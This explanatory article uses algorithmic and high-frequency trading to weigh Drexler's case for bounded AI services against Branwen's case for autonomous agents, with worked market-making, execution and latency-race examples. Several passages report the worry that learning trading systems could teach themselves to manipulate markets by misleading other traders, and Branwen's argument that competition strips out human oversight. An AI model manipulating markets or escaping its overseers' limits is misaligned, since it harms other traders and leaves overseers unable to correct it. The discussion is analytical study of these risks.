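# Algorithmic and high-frequency trading as evidence on bounded versus autonomous AI

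## What do people claim trading shows about autonomous AI?

In algorithmic trading, a computer program decides the timing, price or size of orders. High-frequency trading (HFT) is algorithmic trading that depends on very fast reactions. HFT programs hold positions briefly and usually end the day with few or none. Rival firms have run such programs against each other for decades with large sums at stake.

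Writers on artificial intelligence take an interest in trading because of a general worry that competition will force people to hand their decisions to autonomous agents. An autonomous agent here is a system that pursues a goal over time and chooses its own means, including means its makers did not list. Trading is a long-running and well-funded contest between machines, so if the worry is right, evidence for it should appear there. Some writers think it already has. Others see only bounded systems, each with a fixed task, a fixed set of actions and limits that somebody else sets, and conclude that such systems are enough to win.

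K. Eric Drexler (2019) makes the fullest case for bounded systems in *Reframing Superintelligence*. In his discussion of trading, he expects machines to control individual trades and people to keep making the higher-level decisions. Gwern Branwen, an independent essayist, argues the opposite in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, saying that competitors remove people from any fast process because people slow it down. Scientific American's *A “Futurehunter” Examines the Dangers of Stock Trading* presents a looser version of this argument, calling HFT "an instance of the future playing itself out today".

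### A market in miniature

An exchange keeps an order book, a list of waiting buy and sell orders sorted by price and then, at most venues, by time of arrival. Here is an invented example for one stock.

| Price | Shares for sale | Shares wanted |
|---|---|---|
| $10.04 | 700 | |
| $10.03 | 500 | |
| $10.02 | 300 | |
| $10.00 | | 400 |
| $9.99 | | 600 |

A market maker is a trader who offers to both buy and sell. Suppose one has placed an order to buy 100 shares at $10.00 and another to sell 100 at $10.02. If these are the best prices available, the two-cent gap between them is the spread. If one trader sells the market maker 100 shares at $10.00 and another buys them at $10.02, the market maker earns $2 and ends up holding no shares.

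If a pension fund buys 1,000 shares all at once, it might get 300 at $10.02, 500 at $10.03 and 200 at $10.04, and pay $10,029. An execution algorithm, a program that splits a large order into small ones to get a better price, might buy 100 at a time and wait for new sellers in between. If every piece trades at $10.02, the fund pays $10,020 and saves $9, but the price could rise while it waits. The fund has already decided to buy, and the program only carries out the purchase. Even so, other programs can exploit it. One common execution algorithm, VWAP, aims for the day's volume-weighted average price. *How to make money in microseconds*, in the London Review of Books, describes "algo-sniffing" programs that detect a large VWAP order and buy the shares before it can.

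Speed matters when the value of the share changes. Suppose news arrives that makes the share worth $10.05 while the market maker's offer to sell 100 at $10.02 is still in the book. If a rival's buy order arrives before the market maker cancels the offer, the market maker sells the shares for $3 less than they are worth. Latency is the delay between an event in the market and a system's response to it. A difference in latency of a few millionths of a second, too short for a person to act, can determine who gets the $3.

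A strategy is a rule or model that turns data into trades, with its own capital and limits. Examples include market making and statistical arbitrage, which is a bet that prices will return to their usual relation. In an example from the London Review of Books article, the relative changes in Delta's and ExxonMobil's share prices normally added up to roughly the relative change in Southwest Airlines'. When that relation broke down for a while, arbitrageurs bet that it would return, and they were usually right. The firm that owns a strategy sets risk limits, which are preset caps on positions, orders or losses. Our market maker's firm might give its program $50,000, forbid it to hold more than 2,000 shares, and halt it after it loses $500 in a day. A kill switch immediately stops a system from sending orders and cancels those still waiting.

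In this market, the program decides prices, sizes, timing and cancellations. People decide which share to trade, how much money to commit, what caps to set, and whether to use the strategy at all. Few people dispute that machines have taken over the fast decisions. The disagreement is about whether competition will push people to hand over the slow ones too.

### Drexler's case for bounded systems

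Drexler's comprehensive AI services (CAIS) model describes advanced AI as many task-focused services, with general agents optional. He argues that military competition, economic competition and the wish to improve human welfare all create demand for services that are broad in scope, high in quality, reliable and easy to get, and that providing them does not require an open-ended agent with its own goals. No single service needs every competence, so developers can build and test parts separately, reuse those that work, and have independent systems check one another. He also expects strong optimization to sharpen task focus, because off-task activity reduces efficiency.

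This argument is somewhat persuasive for the market described above. The firm wants good quotes, so a quoting program that could also draft a business plan would earn nothing extra from that ability, at least while quoting.

Drexler grants that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, that superintelligent-level services would make it easier to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that people will probably build AGI unless somebody prevents them. He also singles out money-maximizers, meaning highly adaptive agents that pursue open-ended goals such as wealth, as a particularly difficult problem, which is an important concession for anyone studying trading firms.

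Drexler divides human oversight into participation, where people act inside the process and may delay it; guidance, where they set objectives and assess results; and monitoring, where they watch in order to intervene. He argues that guidance and monitoring can happen outside the loop and so don't slow the process. He is discussing basic AI research and expressly excludes applications that act on the world, as trading does, but the distinction still transfers well. Approving every order would be participation, which adds latency. Latency is unaffected by choosing the strategy and reviewing last month's profit, which is guidance, or by watching positions, ready to use the kill switch, which is monitoring.

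In his chapter on competition, Drexler gives missile guidance and financial trading as examples of tactical tasks, which he says favour direct AI control because a slow or poor decision loses. Strategic decisions have higher stakes, less urgency and often ambiguous criteria. He argues that people can use AI's competence in these decisions without giving up control, because a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options. His example is American nuclear strategy, which planners revised over decades and which still provides for a very fast response. Under time pressure, a leader could make a quick gut choice from a menu of good options. Drexler thinks that surprises requiring a superhumanly fast rethink of strategy will be rare, and that senior people will keep their authority unless someone forcibly removes them.

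Drexler predicted that programs would make decisions like HFT orders without human approval, so such programs do not refute him. The weak spot in his argument is its division of decisions into two kinds, those too fast for people to make, like a microsecond quote, and those so slow that speed is worthless, like a ten-year plan. Many of a trading firm's decisions fall in between, such as retuning a model, pausing a strategy that has started to lose, or moving capital between strategies during the day. Drexler gives little guidance about whether firms will automate these decisions, and his forecast rests on general reasoning about incentives rather than on data from firms.

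### The case that trading favours agents

Drexler's critics in online discussions of AI safety cited trading almost immediately. One objection is that, although most people would accept a delay of hours or months for human checking in a field like medicine, high-speed stock trading is the realistic case where waiting for humans would create a strong incentive to use an agent. Its proponents add that trading systems already pursue profit faster than anyone can supervise, and cite the flash crash of May 2010, when US share prices plunged and largely recovered within the hour. This objection mostly restates Drexler's own tactical case.

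A bolder claim is that high-frequency traders are already agents, because they act on the world with no human in between and have a utility function (a score that the system tries to maximize), namely profit. Those who hold this view concede that these agents are very stupid, since an HFT program picks among securities and never considers becoming an entrepreneur. That concession undermines most of the claim. If "agent" means anything that acts without asking permission, factory robots and thermostats also qualify. Under a stricter definition, an agent must choose its own means, and the quoting program in the example can only place and cancel orders. Profit isn't necessarily the program's goal either. It may simply follow a quoting rule, and its owners check afterwards whether the rule made money. Another definition used in these debates counts a system as an agent only if it chooses actions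 by predicting their results. Only some trading programs would meet that definition.

Some people argue that trading is a central example of AI risk because it is both likely to attract leading AI and prone to dangerous failure. Sceptics object that the really lucrative trades come from building a company around a new product, which a trading system cannot do, and that strict latency limits leave an HFT program no time to run a heavy machine-learning model. A good answer to the latency objection is that a slow learning system could run in the background, tuning the fast programs and eventually designing them, while the fast programs trade. Machine control could then extend from placing orders to designing strategies without slowing the trades.

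Gwern Branwen makes the most careful argument. He contrasts a tool AI, which calculates the best action and shows it to a person, with an agent AI, which carries out the action itself. He then applies Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If one part of a process takes a fraction *f* of the total time, speeding up that part can make the whole process at most 1/(1 − *f*) times as fast. Branwen argues that if a human overseer accounts for 50% of the latency of an HFT algorithm's decisions, speeding up the rest can at most double the firm's speed, which is "a crippling disadvantage" against a rival without the overseer.

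His 50% understates the human's share of the delay. If a person takes a quarter of a second to approve an order and the program takes ten microseconds, the person accounts for about 99.996% of the delay, and removing them makes the system about 25,000 times faster, so the argument holds for single orders.

But Amdahl's law covers only steps that lie in series, so it gives no reason to remove the manager who set the $500 loss cap before the market opened or the colleague watching the screen. Branwen replies that people outside the loop come too late. He finds the 2012 disaster at Knight Capital, a US trading firm that a faulty program nearly destroyed, unsurprising, because no HFT firm could stay profitable with many humans in its loops, and so losses mount while people work out what is wrong. Such delays can indeed be expensive, since a program losing $1,000 a second would lose $300,000 if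 people needed five minutes to stop it. But an automatic cap at $500, which is a bounded device, would stop it in half a second. Slow supervisors are therefore a reason to build fast limits, and whether they are also a reason to build an agent is a separate question. On that question, Branwen appeals to what owners want, writing that "we want a money pump spitting cash at us" and that nobody wants excellent advice about which stock to buy for a few microseconds.

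Branwen's other examples challenge Drexler more strongly. In "advanced chess", where a person plays with a computer's help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. Later the players picked among moves that the engine suggested, which is how Drexler recommends making strategic decisions. By around 2007, opponents could exploit the players' own mistakes, even misclicks. Branwen argues more broadly that people who can't check a machine's choices lose their own skill and end up approving whatever it chooses, and he sees signs of this among the crews who oversee American military drones. Chess differs from running a firm, though, because both sides agree on a fixed goal, while Drexler's strategic decisions have ambiguous criteria. People also kept a role in advanced chess, shifting from choosing moves to preparing openings.

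Branwen lists factors that may slow or stop the adoption of agents, including regulation, fear of rare but very bad outcomes, and worry about many systems failing together. All of these constrain trading firms. He says "The pressure will always be there", which may be true, but it leaves open how strong that pressure is compared with the constraints.

According to a 2017 article by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, firms accept the dangers of automated trading because having the fastest technology keeps them in business. The article quotes Lawrence Pingree, an analyst at the consultancy Gartner, on the Knight affair. "Computers do what they're told," he says, describing a danger that comes from programs following instructions. The computer scientist Michael Wellman, in the same article, worries instead that AI systems will learn to manipulate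 markets. For example, a program built to buy a stock at $30 in one market and sell it at $32 in another might discover that it can create the price gap by misleading other traders, a method its makers never gave it.

Even a trading system that isn't autonomous could be dangerous. In *Monsters in the deep?*, a speech published by the Bank of England, Jonathan Hall recalls that researchers could make a neural network misclassify a picture, for example labelling a panda as a gibbon, by altering it in ways people wouldn't notice. He asks whether a tiny change in market prices might similarly flip a trading signal from "buy" to "strong sell". A network that only emits a signal and operates under strict limits is bounded, but it could still fail this way.

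### Five questions to ask of a trading system

Since "agent" stretches so easily, it helps to break the idea into parts that one can check against a real system.

1. How wide is its goal? "Buy these 1,000 shares near the day's average price" is narrow. "Make money" is about as wide as goals get.
2. How long does it persist? An execution algorithm finishes when the order fills. A system that carries plans and positions from month to month has more room to pursue something.
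3. Which actions may it take? Placing and cancelling orders in one share is a short list. Opening accounts, writing code, hiring people or sending messages would make a long one.
4. Does it change itself? A program may keep fixed rules, adjust a few parameters within a range, or rewrite its own method.
5. Who sets its capital and limits? A person may do it, or another program, or the system itself.

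The first two are close to Drexler's own view, according to Bayesian Investor's interpretation of it. In that interpretation, the distinction depends on a system's goals rather than its knowledge, and software becomes more agent-like as its goals cover more domains and longer periods. A trading model could therefore know a great deal about the world economy and remain a bounded service. The blog's clear examples are a service that takes a command, produces a result and returns to its prior state, and a general-purpose agent designed to maximize a company's stock price. Memory complicates the distinction, as Bayesian Investor acknowledges, because some narrow software has to remember. A market-making program, for example, must track how many shares it holds, and its next quote may depend on that, but its task doesn't broaden as it trades.

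The remaining three come from the arguments above. Wellman's worry concerns the list of possible actions, which can be longer than it looks because placing and cancelling orders is enough to mislead other traders. The suggestion about slow learning systems that design fast ones concerns self-change. It requires looking at the whole arrangement, since the program on the exchange may never alter itself while a second system replaces it every night. Drexler and Branwen disagree most directly over who sets capital and limits. A signature doesn't settle that question, because if a committee approves every allocation a model proposes and has never changed one, the model is setting the capital.

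A system can come out differently on each of the five. A statistical-arbitrage strategy might run for years and retrain every week, yet be able only to trade 200 listed shares within a cap that a risk manager controls. Calling it "an agent" or "a tool" leaves out most of this information.

Branwen and Drexler both predict that no human approves individual orders, so that fact supports neither side. It would support Branwen's side if firms that let systems choose strategies, move capital or reset their own limits earned more than firms that keep those decisions with people, and if the second group then copied the first or shrank. Weaker evidence would be that firms are quietly loosening limits to keep up, or that human reviews have become a formality. It would support Drexler's side if the most profitable firms, after decades of competition, still ran narrow programs and paid people well to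 decide what the programs are for. That evidence would be stronger if those firms had tried something more autonomous and gone back.

A result of that second kind can be misread in two ways. Regulators may require human control, in which case its survival is little evidence of what competition alone would produce. Also, for most of the history of electronic trading, no general agent was capable enough to be trusted with a strategy, so the absence of autonomous traders in 2005 is weak evidence that they lose in competition. How firms behave once capable agents are for sale would be better evidence.

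## What does a trading algorithm decide for itself?

Suppose the market maker's program from the earlier example, which its firm caps at 2,000 shares, already holds 1,950, and the best prices in the order book are still $10.00 to buy and $10.02 to sell. The program goes from market data to an order in a tiny fraction of a second, but people decided most of what happens in that time long beforehand.

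### One order, from data to fill

The exchange sends out a message whenever someone adds or cancels an order or a trade takes place. The program uses these messages to keep its own copy of the order book. It makes no choices at this step, because the firm's staff picked the share, the exchange and the data feed.

The algorithm next forecasts the price a moment from now. *Machine Learning in Trading Algorithms*, by the Dutch markets regulator AFM, describes how this works at a sample of Dutch high-frequency firms that the regulator surveyed and interviewed in 2022. At those firms, 80% to 100% of the algorithms trading shares and futures had a machine-learning component. Almost all of it was supervised learning, in which a model learns from past examples with known answers. The models ranged from linear regression to neural networks and used hundreds or thousands of features, meaning numbers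 computed from market data. Separate features might measure the imbalance between buy and sell orders over the last one, ten and twenty microseconds. None of the models used data on the performance of the companies whose shares were traded.

Staff choose the features and what the model should predict. Training then sets the weights, which determine how much each feature counts, and the firms update them regularly. People control the weights less directly than any other part of the process, and with a thousand features it may be hard to say afterwards why a forecast changed.

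A rule then turns the forecast into orders. If the forecast is $10.013, the rule might subtract 0.3 cents because the program holds a lot of stock, then quote one cent either side of the result, at $10.00 and $10.02. The AFM found that programmers had hard-coded how the programs respond to a forecast, and that the programs could only send, change or cancel orders. Its example is a single "if" statement that sends a buy order when the model predicts a higher price one second ahead. A firm can replace a trader's rule of thumb with a regression inside that statement and leave the rest of the program unchanged. The AFM found no model at these firms that learned for itself which action to take.

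The AFM warns that its sample doesn't represent high-frequency trading in general and that its findings could soon be out of date. Proprietary traders, who trade with their own firm's money, reported in the AFM's *AI in the Dutch Asset Management Sector* (2026) that they use AI for price forecasts and for "optimizing trading strategies". That phrase could mean anything from adjusting a rule to replacing it, so the 2022 finding may no longer hold everywhere.

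Separate code now compares the market maker's proposed orders with the firm's caps. It rejects the buy order, because buying 100 more shares could take the program's position to 2,050, and approves the sell order, which joins the queue at $10.02. Whether the sell order fills depends on other traders. If it does, the program records a position of 1,850 shares, and its buy order clears the check on the next pass.

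### The Avellaneda–Stoikov model

The 0.3 cents in that example was made up. Avellaneda and Stoikov (2008), in *High-frequency trading in a limit order book*, derived how large such an adjustment should be. In 1981, Thomas Ho and Hans Stoll had calculated the best prices for a dealer with no competitors, and Avellaneda and Stoikov adapted that work to a modern order book.

Their dealer keeps one offer to buy a share and one offer to sell a share in the market until a fixed closing time, and can change both at no cost. The mid-price, halfway between the best buying and selling prices, moves at random with no trend. The dealer values any leftover stock at the closing mid-price, and dislikes uncertainty about the final total. The approximate solution has two formulas:

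r = s − qγσ²(T − t)

total spread = γσ²(T − t) + (2/γ) ln(1 + γ/k)

- r is the reservation price, the dealer's private valuation of a share given the stock already on hand. The quotes sit half the spread below it and half the spread above it.
- s is the current mid-price.
- q is the number of shares held. It is negative if the dealer has sold borrowed shares.
- γ (gamma) is the dealer's aversion to risk. The closer it is to zero, the more the dealer cares only about average profit.
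- σ (sigma) is volatility, the typical size of price moves over one unit of time.
- T is the closing time and t is the time now, so T − t is the time left.
- k measures how quickly business dries up as a quote moves away from the mid-price. At a distance δ (delta), orders reach the dealer at the rate A·e^(−kδ), where A is the rate at the mid-price itself. A drops out of both formulas.
- ln is the natural logarithm.

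Suppose the share trades at s = 100 and the dealer holds q = 5 shares, with γ = 0.1, σ = 2, k = 1.5 and half a day left, so T − t = 0.5. The reservation price is 100 − 5 × 0.1 × 4 × 0.5 = 99. The spread is 0.2 + 20 × ln(1.0667), or about 1.49. The program offers to buy at about 98.25 and sell at about 99.75. If the dealer held no shares, it would quote about 99.25 and 100.75.

Holding stock lowers both prices because buying another share adds risk and selling one removes it. In the model, holding q shares until the close is as bad as losing γq²σ²(T − t)/2 for certain. That is $1.60 for four shares, $2.50 for five and $3.60 for six. For a dealer with five shares, a sixth would add $1.10 of risk, so the dealer breaks even on buying it at $98.90. Selling one of the five would remove 90 cents of risk, so the dealer breaks even on the sale at $99.10. The reservation price is the average of those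 two prices, and the 20 cents between them is the γσ²(T − t) part of the spread. The remaining $1.29 of the spread is the dealer's margin, which depends mostly on k.

The selling price of 99.75 is below the mid-price, so the dealer gives up an average of 25 cents by selling a share there instead of holding it to the close, in exchange for carrying less risk. The lower prices also attract buyers and deter sellers, and with these numbers buyers arrive about 20 times as fast as sellers, so the dealer tends to sell off the five shares. If only a tenth of a day were left, the reservation price would be 99.80, because the market price would have less time to move. *Optimal Market Making in Prediction Markets* (2026) describes this pattern as typical of market makers, who offer more competitive selling prices when they hold stock and more competitive buying prices when they are short.

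Avellaneda and Stoikov tested the formulas on 1,000 simulated sessions at each of three levels of risk aversion. They compared the results with those of a simpler strategy that used the same average spread but always centred it on the mid-price.

| γ | Average profit with the inventory adjustment (standard deviation) | Average profit without it (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 68.6 (8.7) | 68.8 (12.8) |
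| 0.1 | 65.0 (6.6) | 68.4 (12.7) |
| 1 | 31.4 (5.0) | 44.0 (11.0) |

The adjustment lowered average profit every time and made it steadier. The simulated market followed the model's assumptions, so these figures don't show how much the formulas would earn on a real exchange. In particular, the model leaves out traders who know something the dealer doesn't. *Robust Market Making* (2025) notes that market makers can lose money to such traders, and discusses later work that adjusts the quotes to allow for errors in the model.

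People set some of the inputs, and the program measures others. According to Hummingbot's *Guide to the Avellaneda Stoikov strategy*, the manual for an open-source trading program, the user can set the length of the session, which is necessary because cryptocurrency markets never close. The program takes volatility from the market. The user can set γ, which controls the appetite for risk, by hand or let the software calculate it.

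### Selling a million shares on a schedule

An execution algorithm starts from a decision that somebody else has made. Almgren and Chriss (1999), in *Optimal Execution of Portfolio Transactions*, asked how a trader should sell X shares by time T. Selling fast pushes the price down, and selling slowly leaves the trader exposed to price moves in the meantime. Their answer is the schedule that minimises

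E + λV

where E is the expected cost of trading, V is the variance of that cost, and λ (lambda) is the trader's aversion to risk. If the price drops in proportion to the speed of selling and otherwise moves at random, the number of shares still unsold at time t should be

x(t) = X · sinh(κ(T − t)) / sinh(κT)

Here sinh is the hyperbolic sine, which grows almost exponentially, and κ (kappa) measures urgency. It is roughly √(λσ²/η), where σ is again volatility and η (eta) is the temporary price drop per unit of selling speed. Selling is faster when the share is more volatile or the trader is more nervous, and slower when the share is harder to sell.

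In their example, a trader has five days to sell a million shares priced at $50, in a market that trades five million shares a day. With κ at about 0.6 per day, the formula gives daily sales of roughly 455,000, 250,000, 145,000, 85,000 and 65,000 shares. By their cost formulas, selling 200,000 shares a day would cost less on average, about $660,000 instead of about $900,000, but the standard deviation of the cost would be over $1 million instead of about $600,000.

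The whole selling schedule is set before the first sale. Almgren and Chriss prove that recalculating partway through gives the rest of the original schedule, because in their model past price moves don't help predict future ones. If price moves did have a short-run pattern, adapting to it would gain the trader $19 to $2,571 a day in their examples, and the gain would not grow with the size of the order. This is a small piece of evidence on bounded versus autonomous AI, because giving the program more discretion would earn little, at least under their simplified account of how selling moves prices.

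They do leave room for judgment in unusual events. Before a scheduled announcement, such as a company's earnings, the trader can prepare a separate trading schedule for each possible result, but must then recognise which result occurred. For surprises, they advise watching the market and reacting quickly.

Real execution programs usually have more to do than this, because they must also decide how to spread each day's shares over the day, down to the second. But they don't decide whether to sell. *High Frequency Market Making* describes a growing number of layers between the bank or hedge fund that forms a long-term strategy and the broker or program that carries it out. Only the broker or program needs to predict where the price will go in the next few moments.

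### Arbitrage between two exchanges

Cross-market arbitrage can run on an even simpler rule. Suppose the same share is on sale for $10.02 in New York while a buyer in Chicago is bidding $10.05. A program buys 100 shares in New York and sells 100 in Chicago, and if fees come to a cent a share, it makes $2. The rule is to trade whenever the gap exceeds the fees plus a margin the firm has set. The program works out only whether the gap is wide enough and how many shares are available at both prices.

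Sometimes one order fills and the other doesn't. If the Chicago bid disappears before the program can sell to it, the firm is left with 100 shares it never meant to hold. Its programmers must write a rule for this in advance, such as selling at once even at a loss.

### The five questions applied

| | Market making | Scheduled execution | Cross-market arbitrage |
|---|---|---|---|
| How wide is the goal? | Earn the spread in one share without holding too much of it | Sell a given number of shares by a deadline | Collect price gaps in one share between two exchanges |
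| How long does it persist? | A trading session, with its position carried from quote to quote | Until the order is complete | Moments per trade |
| Which actions may it take? | Post, change and cancel quotes | Send pieces of one order | Buy on one exchange and sell on the other |
| Does it change itself? | Not its formula, though new estimates of σ and k change its quotes | No, the schedule is fixed | No, though the firm may adjust its margin |
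| Who sets its capital and limits? | The firm | The client sets the size and deadline, and the broker may add caps | The firm |

All three are bounded systems. Market making comes closest to being autonomous because its past trades affect what it does next, but that doesn't expand what it can do. Avellaneda and Stoikov also describe a version with no closing time, in which the formula includes a maximum inventory, and *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making on Prediction-Market Order Books* (2026) cites later work that solved the problem with inventory constraints. With such a limit, a program can run indefinitely without exceeding its maximum inventory.

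The self-change row is the most likely to shift. *Zero-shot adaptation to order book dynamics* (2026) keeps the general shape of the Avellaneda–Stoikov quotes but has the program estimate its own objective from recent rewards. The program buys more aggressively when the estimate favours holding stock and sells more aggressively when it favours a short position. The designers still set the formula, but no longer set how much stock the program should aim to hold.

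Even a program with a short list of actions might use ordinary orders to mislead other traders, as Wellman worries. In the Avellaneda–Stoikov model this could never be profitable, because the mid-price moves at random whatever the dealer quotes. Real prices do respond to quotes, and *Performative Market Making* (2025) shows that the inventory rule can push the price even when the market maker has no opinion about where it is heading. A program running the formula may therefore affect the market in ways the formula leaves out, though it cannot plan to do so. A system that learned by trial and reward could take these effects into account, and the AFM thinks it likely that such a system would learn to manipulate the market.

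### Does such a program have a utility function?

The claim that high-frequency traders are agents because they have a utility function, namely profit, is half right about the market maker. Avellaneda and Stoikov give their dealer an explicit utility function, −e^(−γW), where W is cash plus the value of the remaining stock at the close, and the dealer maximises its expected value. Almgren and Chriss likewise give their trader a quantity to minimise, but the arbitrage program needs only a threshold.

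But the utility function isn't profit. In the simulations, the dealer who followed it earned less on average than one who ignored inventory. An owner who wanted only the highest average profit would have set γ near zero.

The utility function is also much narrower than its name suggests. Nothing that happens after the closing time counts towards it. The dealer's utility rises with wealth, but under the particular function that Avellaneda and Stoikov chose, the reservation price doesn't depend on wealth, so a program with ten times the cash would post the same quotes. The program chooses only two numbers, the distances of its quotes from the mid-price. The formula optimizes only those distances, so no increase in computing power would lead the program to raise capital, move to another market or rewrite its objective.

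The definition of an agent as something that chooses actions by predicting their results is harder to apply. The market-making formula reflects a prediction, since it accounts for how often each quote would fill. But the mathematicians did that reasoning when they derived the formula, and the program only does arithmetic at trading time. Another program could arrive at the same prices by searching through possible quotes and their consequences on every pass. Under this definition, only the second program would be an agent, although no other trader could tell the two apart.

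Regulators use "autonomously" in a much weaker sense, to mean that a computer works out some detail of the order. CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* reports that the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), in guidance issued in February 2026, defines a trading strategy as decision logic that "autonomously pursues a defined trading objective", with market making, arbitrage and execution as examples. All three programs here meet this definition. The guidance is so broad that it may cover systems whose orders a person must still authorise, according to Macfarlanes' *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence ESMA supervisory briefing*.

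Software developers use "agent" in another sense. The software blogger Simon Willison defines an AI agent as a language model that runs "tools in a loop" to reach an objective. Our market maker has a loop and an objective, but it doesn't choose its tools, because its steps run in the same order on every pass.

These programs are agents in the sense that they act without anyone approving each trade, and the market maker is also one in that its actions maximise a stated quantity. None of them is an autonomous agent in the sense that matters to Branwen and Drexler, because none can choose means that its makers didn't list. The trading firm fits that description better because it pursues profit for years, raises money, enters and leaves markets, and replaces its programs when they stop making money.

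## Does speed or intelligence win in high-frequency trading?

In the Avellaneda–Stoikov model, a dealer can change its quotes instantly, but on a real exchange a rival's order may arrive before the dealer's cancellation. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”*, call this latency arbitrage when the opportunity is so obvious and mechanical that who gets it depends almost entirely on speed.

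### Five firms and one stale quote

Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, model a market in which every firm receives the same public news at the same moment and understands it equally well. Some firms still profit at others' expense, because the exchange processes messages one at a time.

Suppose the market maker from the earlier example is one of five equally fast firms. Its offer of 100 shares at $10.02 goes stale when news raises the share's value from $10.01 to $10.05.

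1. All five programs receive the news at the same instant.
2. The owner of the offer sends a cancellation. The other four each send an order to buy at $10.02.
3. The five messages reach the exchange almost together, and each is equally likely to be first in line.
4. If the cancellation is first, nobody trades. If a buy order is first, its sender gets the shares for $3 less than they are worth, and the cancellation comes too late.

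The owner therefore loses the race four times in five, at an average cost of $2.40 per race. Each rival wins one time in five, for an average gain of 60 cents per race.

A firm will still post quotes if ordinary customers, who trade for reasons unrelated to the news, pay it enough. Each customer pays the quote's owner one cent a share, or $1 per 100 shares. A firm can earn 60 cents per piece of news by racing against somebody else's quote, so posting a quote must earn at least that much. The owner loses $2.40 per piece of news, so it needs $3 from customers, or three customers, to be left with 60 cents. If only one customer came between one piece of news and the next, the firm would have to quote two cents either side of $10.01 instead of one, which would also cut the prize to $2.

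The number of firms makes no difference to what customers pay. With N firms, the owner loses (N − 1)/N of the prize on average and a rival earns 1/N of it, so the owner always needs the whole prize from customers to be as well off as a rival. Aquilina and colleagues give the general condition, which also allows for traders with private information:

λ_invest · s/2 = (λ_public + λ_private) · L(s/2)

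- λ_invest is how often ordinary investors trade.
- λ_public is how often public news moves the value of the share and starts a race.
- λ_private is how often a trader with private information picks off the quote.
- s is the spread, so s/2 is what an investor pays the dealer per share.
- L(s/2) is the dealer's expected loss per share when news or a better-informed trader catches the quote.

Suppose a supplier offers a faster connection for 30 cents per piece of news. If one firm buys it, that firm wins every race and earns $3 instead of 60 cents, before the connection fee, while the other four earn nothing. So they buy it too. Each firm then wins one race in five, as before, and keeps 30 cents after the fee. All five would be better off if none had bought it, but a firm that gave it up alone would earn nothing.

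The prize stays the same as the race gets faster because it depends on how far the news moves the price and how wide the spread is. In the model, firms keep joining until their total spending on speed equals the prize. If each firm spends 30 cents on connections, there is room for ten firms, which would together spend the $3 they collect.

### Measuring the races

Budish and colleagues studied a futures contract and an exchange-traded fund that both follow the S&P 500 index of US shares. The futures trade in Chicago and the fund on exchanges around New York. Their prices move together almost perfectly over a few minutes but hardly at all over a millisecond, so a jump in Chicago briefly leaves out-of-date quotes in New York. The median opportunity to profit from this delay lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, while the median profit per opportunity barely changed. A firm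 that was fast enough in 2005 would have been far too slow in 2011. Budish and colleagues estimated that this one trade was worth about $75 million a year.

It's hard to generalize from one trade to a whole market because ordinary order-book data record only the messages that succeed. Aquilina and colleagues also obtained the failed messages from the London Stock Exchange. A failed attempt to buy or cancel at a price that somebody else has just taken is a sign of a race. Their sample covered the shares in the FTSE 350 index and, according to NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*, contained 2.2 billion messages from 43 trading days in autumn 2015.

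The average FTSE 100 share had 537 races a day, about one a minute. If messages had arrived at random, fewer than four pairs a day would have landed within 500 microseconds of each other on the same side of the book, so few of these races can be coincidences. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds, and the median margin was 46 microseconds. About 4% of the time, the message that reached the exchange second won because of small random delays inside the exchange's computers. A typical share's races took up a total of 0.043 seconds of the trading day and accounted for about 22% of its volume.

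An average race was worth about £2. In about one in five races, the winner lost money, measured by the market price a second later. Profits across the whole sample were about £132,000 a day, or roughly £42 for every £1 million traded. The study extends that rate to the world's stock markets and estimates profits of about $5 billion a year. Race profits rose and fell closely with trading volume, which partly supports scaling them up by volume, but nine weeks of data from one exchange in 2015 are limited evidence for a worldwide figure.

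In the London races, unlike the five-firm example, quote owners cancelled in time in only about 10% of races. They would have done so more often if they had been as fast as their rivals, but most weren't trying to be the fastest. Six firms won 82% of the races, while traders outside those six had posted 58% of the quotes that got hit. Four of the six took about five times as much liquidity in races as they offered. Aquilina and colleagues show that the model also allows this outcome, in which slow dealers lose every race and charge enough on their other trades to make up for it.

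### Being faster than the others

Baron, Brogaard and colleagues (2017), in *Risk and Return in High-Frequency Trading*, asked whether a firm's speed or its speed ranking explains its earnings. They followed 16 high-frequency firms in 25 large Swedish shares from 2010 to 2014. They measured how quickly a firm sent a new order after someone traded against one of its waiting orders, and took nearly the fastest such response each month. The fastest firm's time fell from about 62 microseconds in 2010 to about 10 in 2014.

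Faster firms earned more, but speed in microseconds had no reliable effect once the statistical model included a firm's speed rank. Firms outside the top five earned about 10,900 kronor a day (about $1,400 at the exchange rate of late 2014). Being in the top five added about 15,500 kronor, and being the fastest added another 24,600, so the fastest firm earned about $6,500 a day, almost five times as much as firms outside the top five.

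The fastest firms were not better judges of the market. Their revenue per krona traded was not consistently higher, but they caught more of the opportunities. This is the clearest evidence that speed matters more than better decisions among the fastest firms. The model also predicts this when everybody understands the news.

Fast firms might earn more because they are also well run, so Baron and colleagues also looked at two occasions when the Stockholm exchange began selling a faster connection. Firms that moved up the speed ranking gained more revenue than those that moved down. Only seven firms changed rank, so this is suggestive at best. The 2019 journal version includes the same finding. An earlier study of US index futures, *Risk and Return in High Frequency Trading* (Baron, Brogaard and Kirilenko, 2014), also found that a few fast firms took a large share of the revenue.

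Two of the Swedish results suggest that some firms chose to compete on something other than speed. Only about half the firms reacted at close to the leaders' speed, and the average reaction time of all 16 stayed near 25 milliseconds for five years. However, the new firms were usually slow, and they were more likely than the others to leave the market.

If competing firms spent the whole prize on speed, they should have little profit left. In the public accounts that Baron and colleagues examined, trading firms kept between 27% and 65% of their trading revenue as profit, and fixed costs such as technology and staff made up only 15% to 30% of total costs. These accounts cover all of a firm's trading, so the races alone may be less profitable. Even so, the model's forecast that competition uses up the entire prize looks too strong.

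### What a few nanoseconds leave room for

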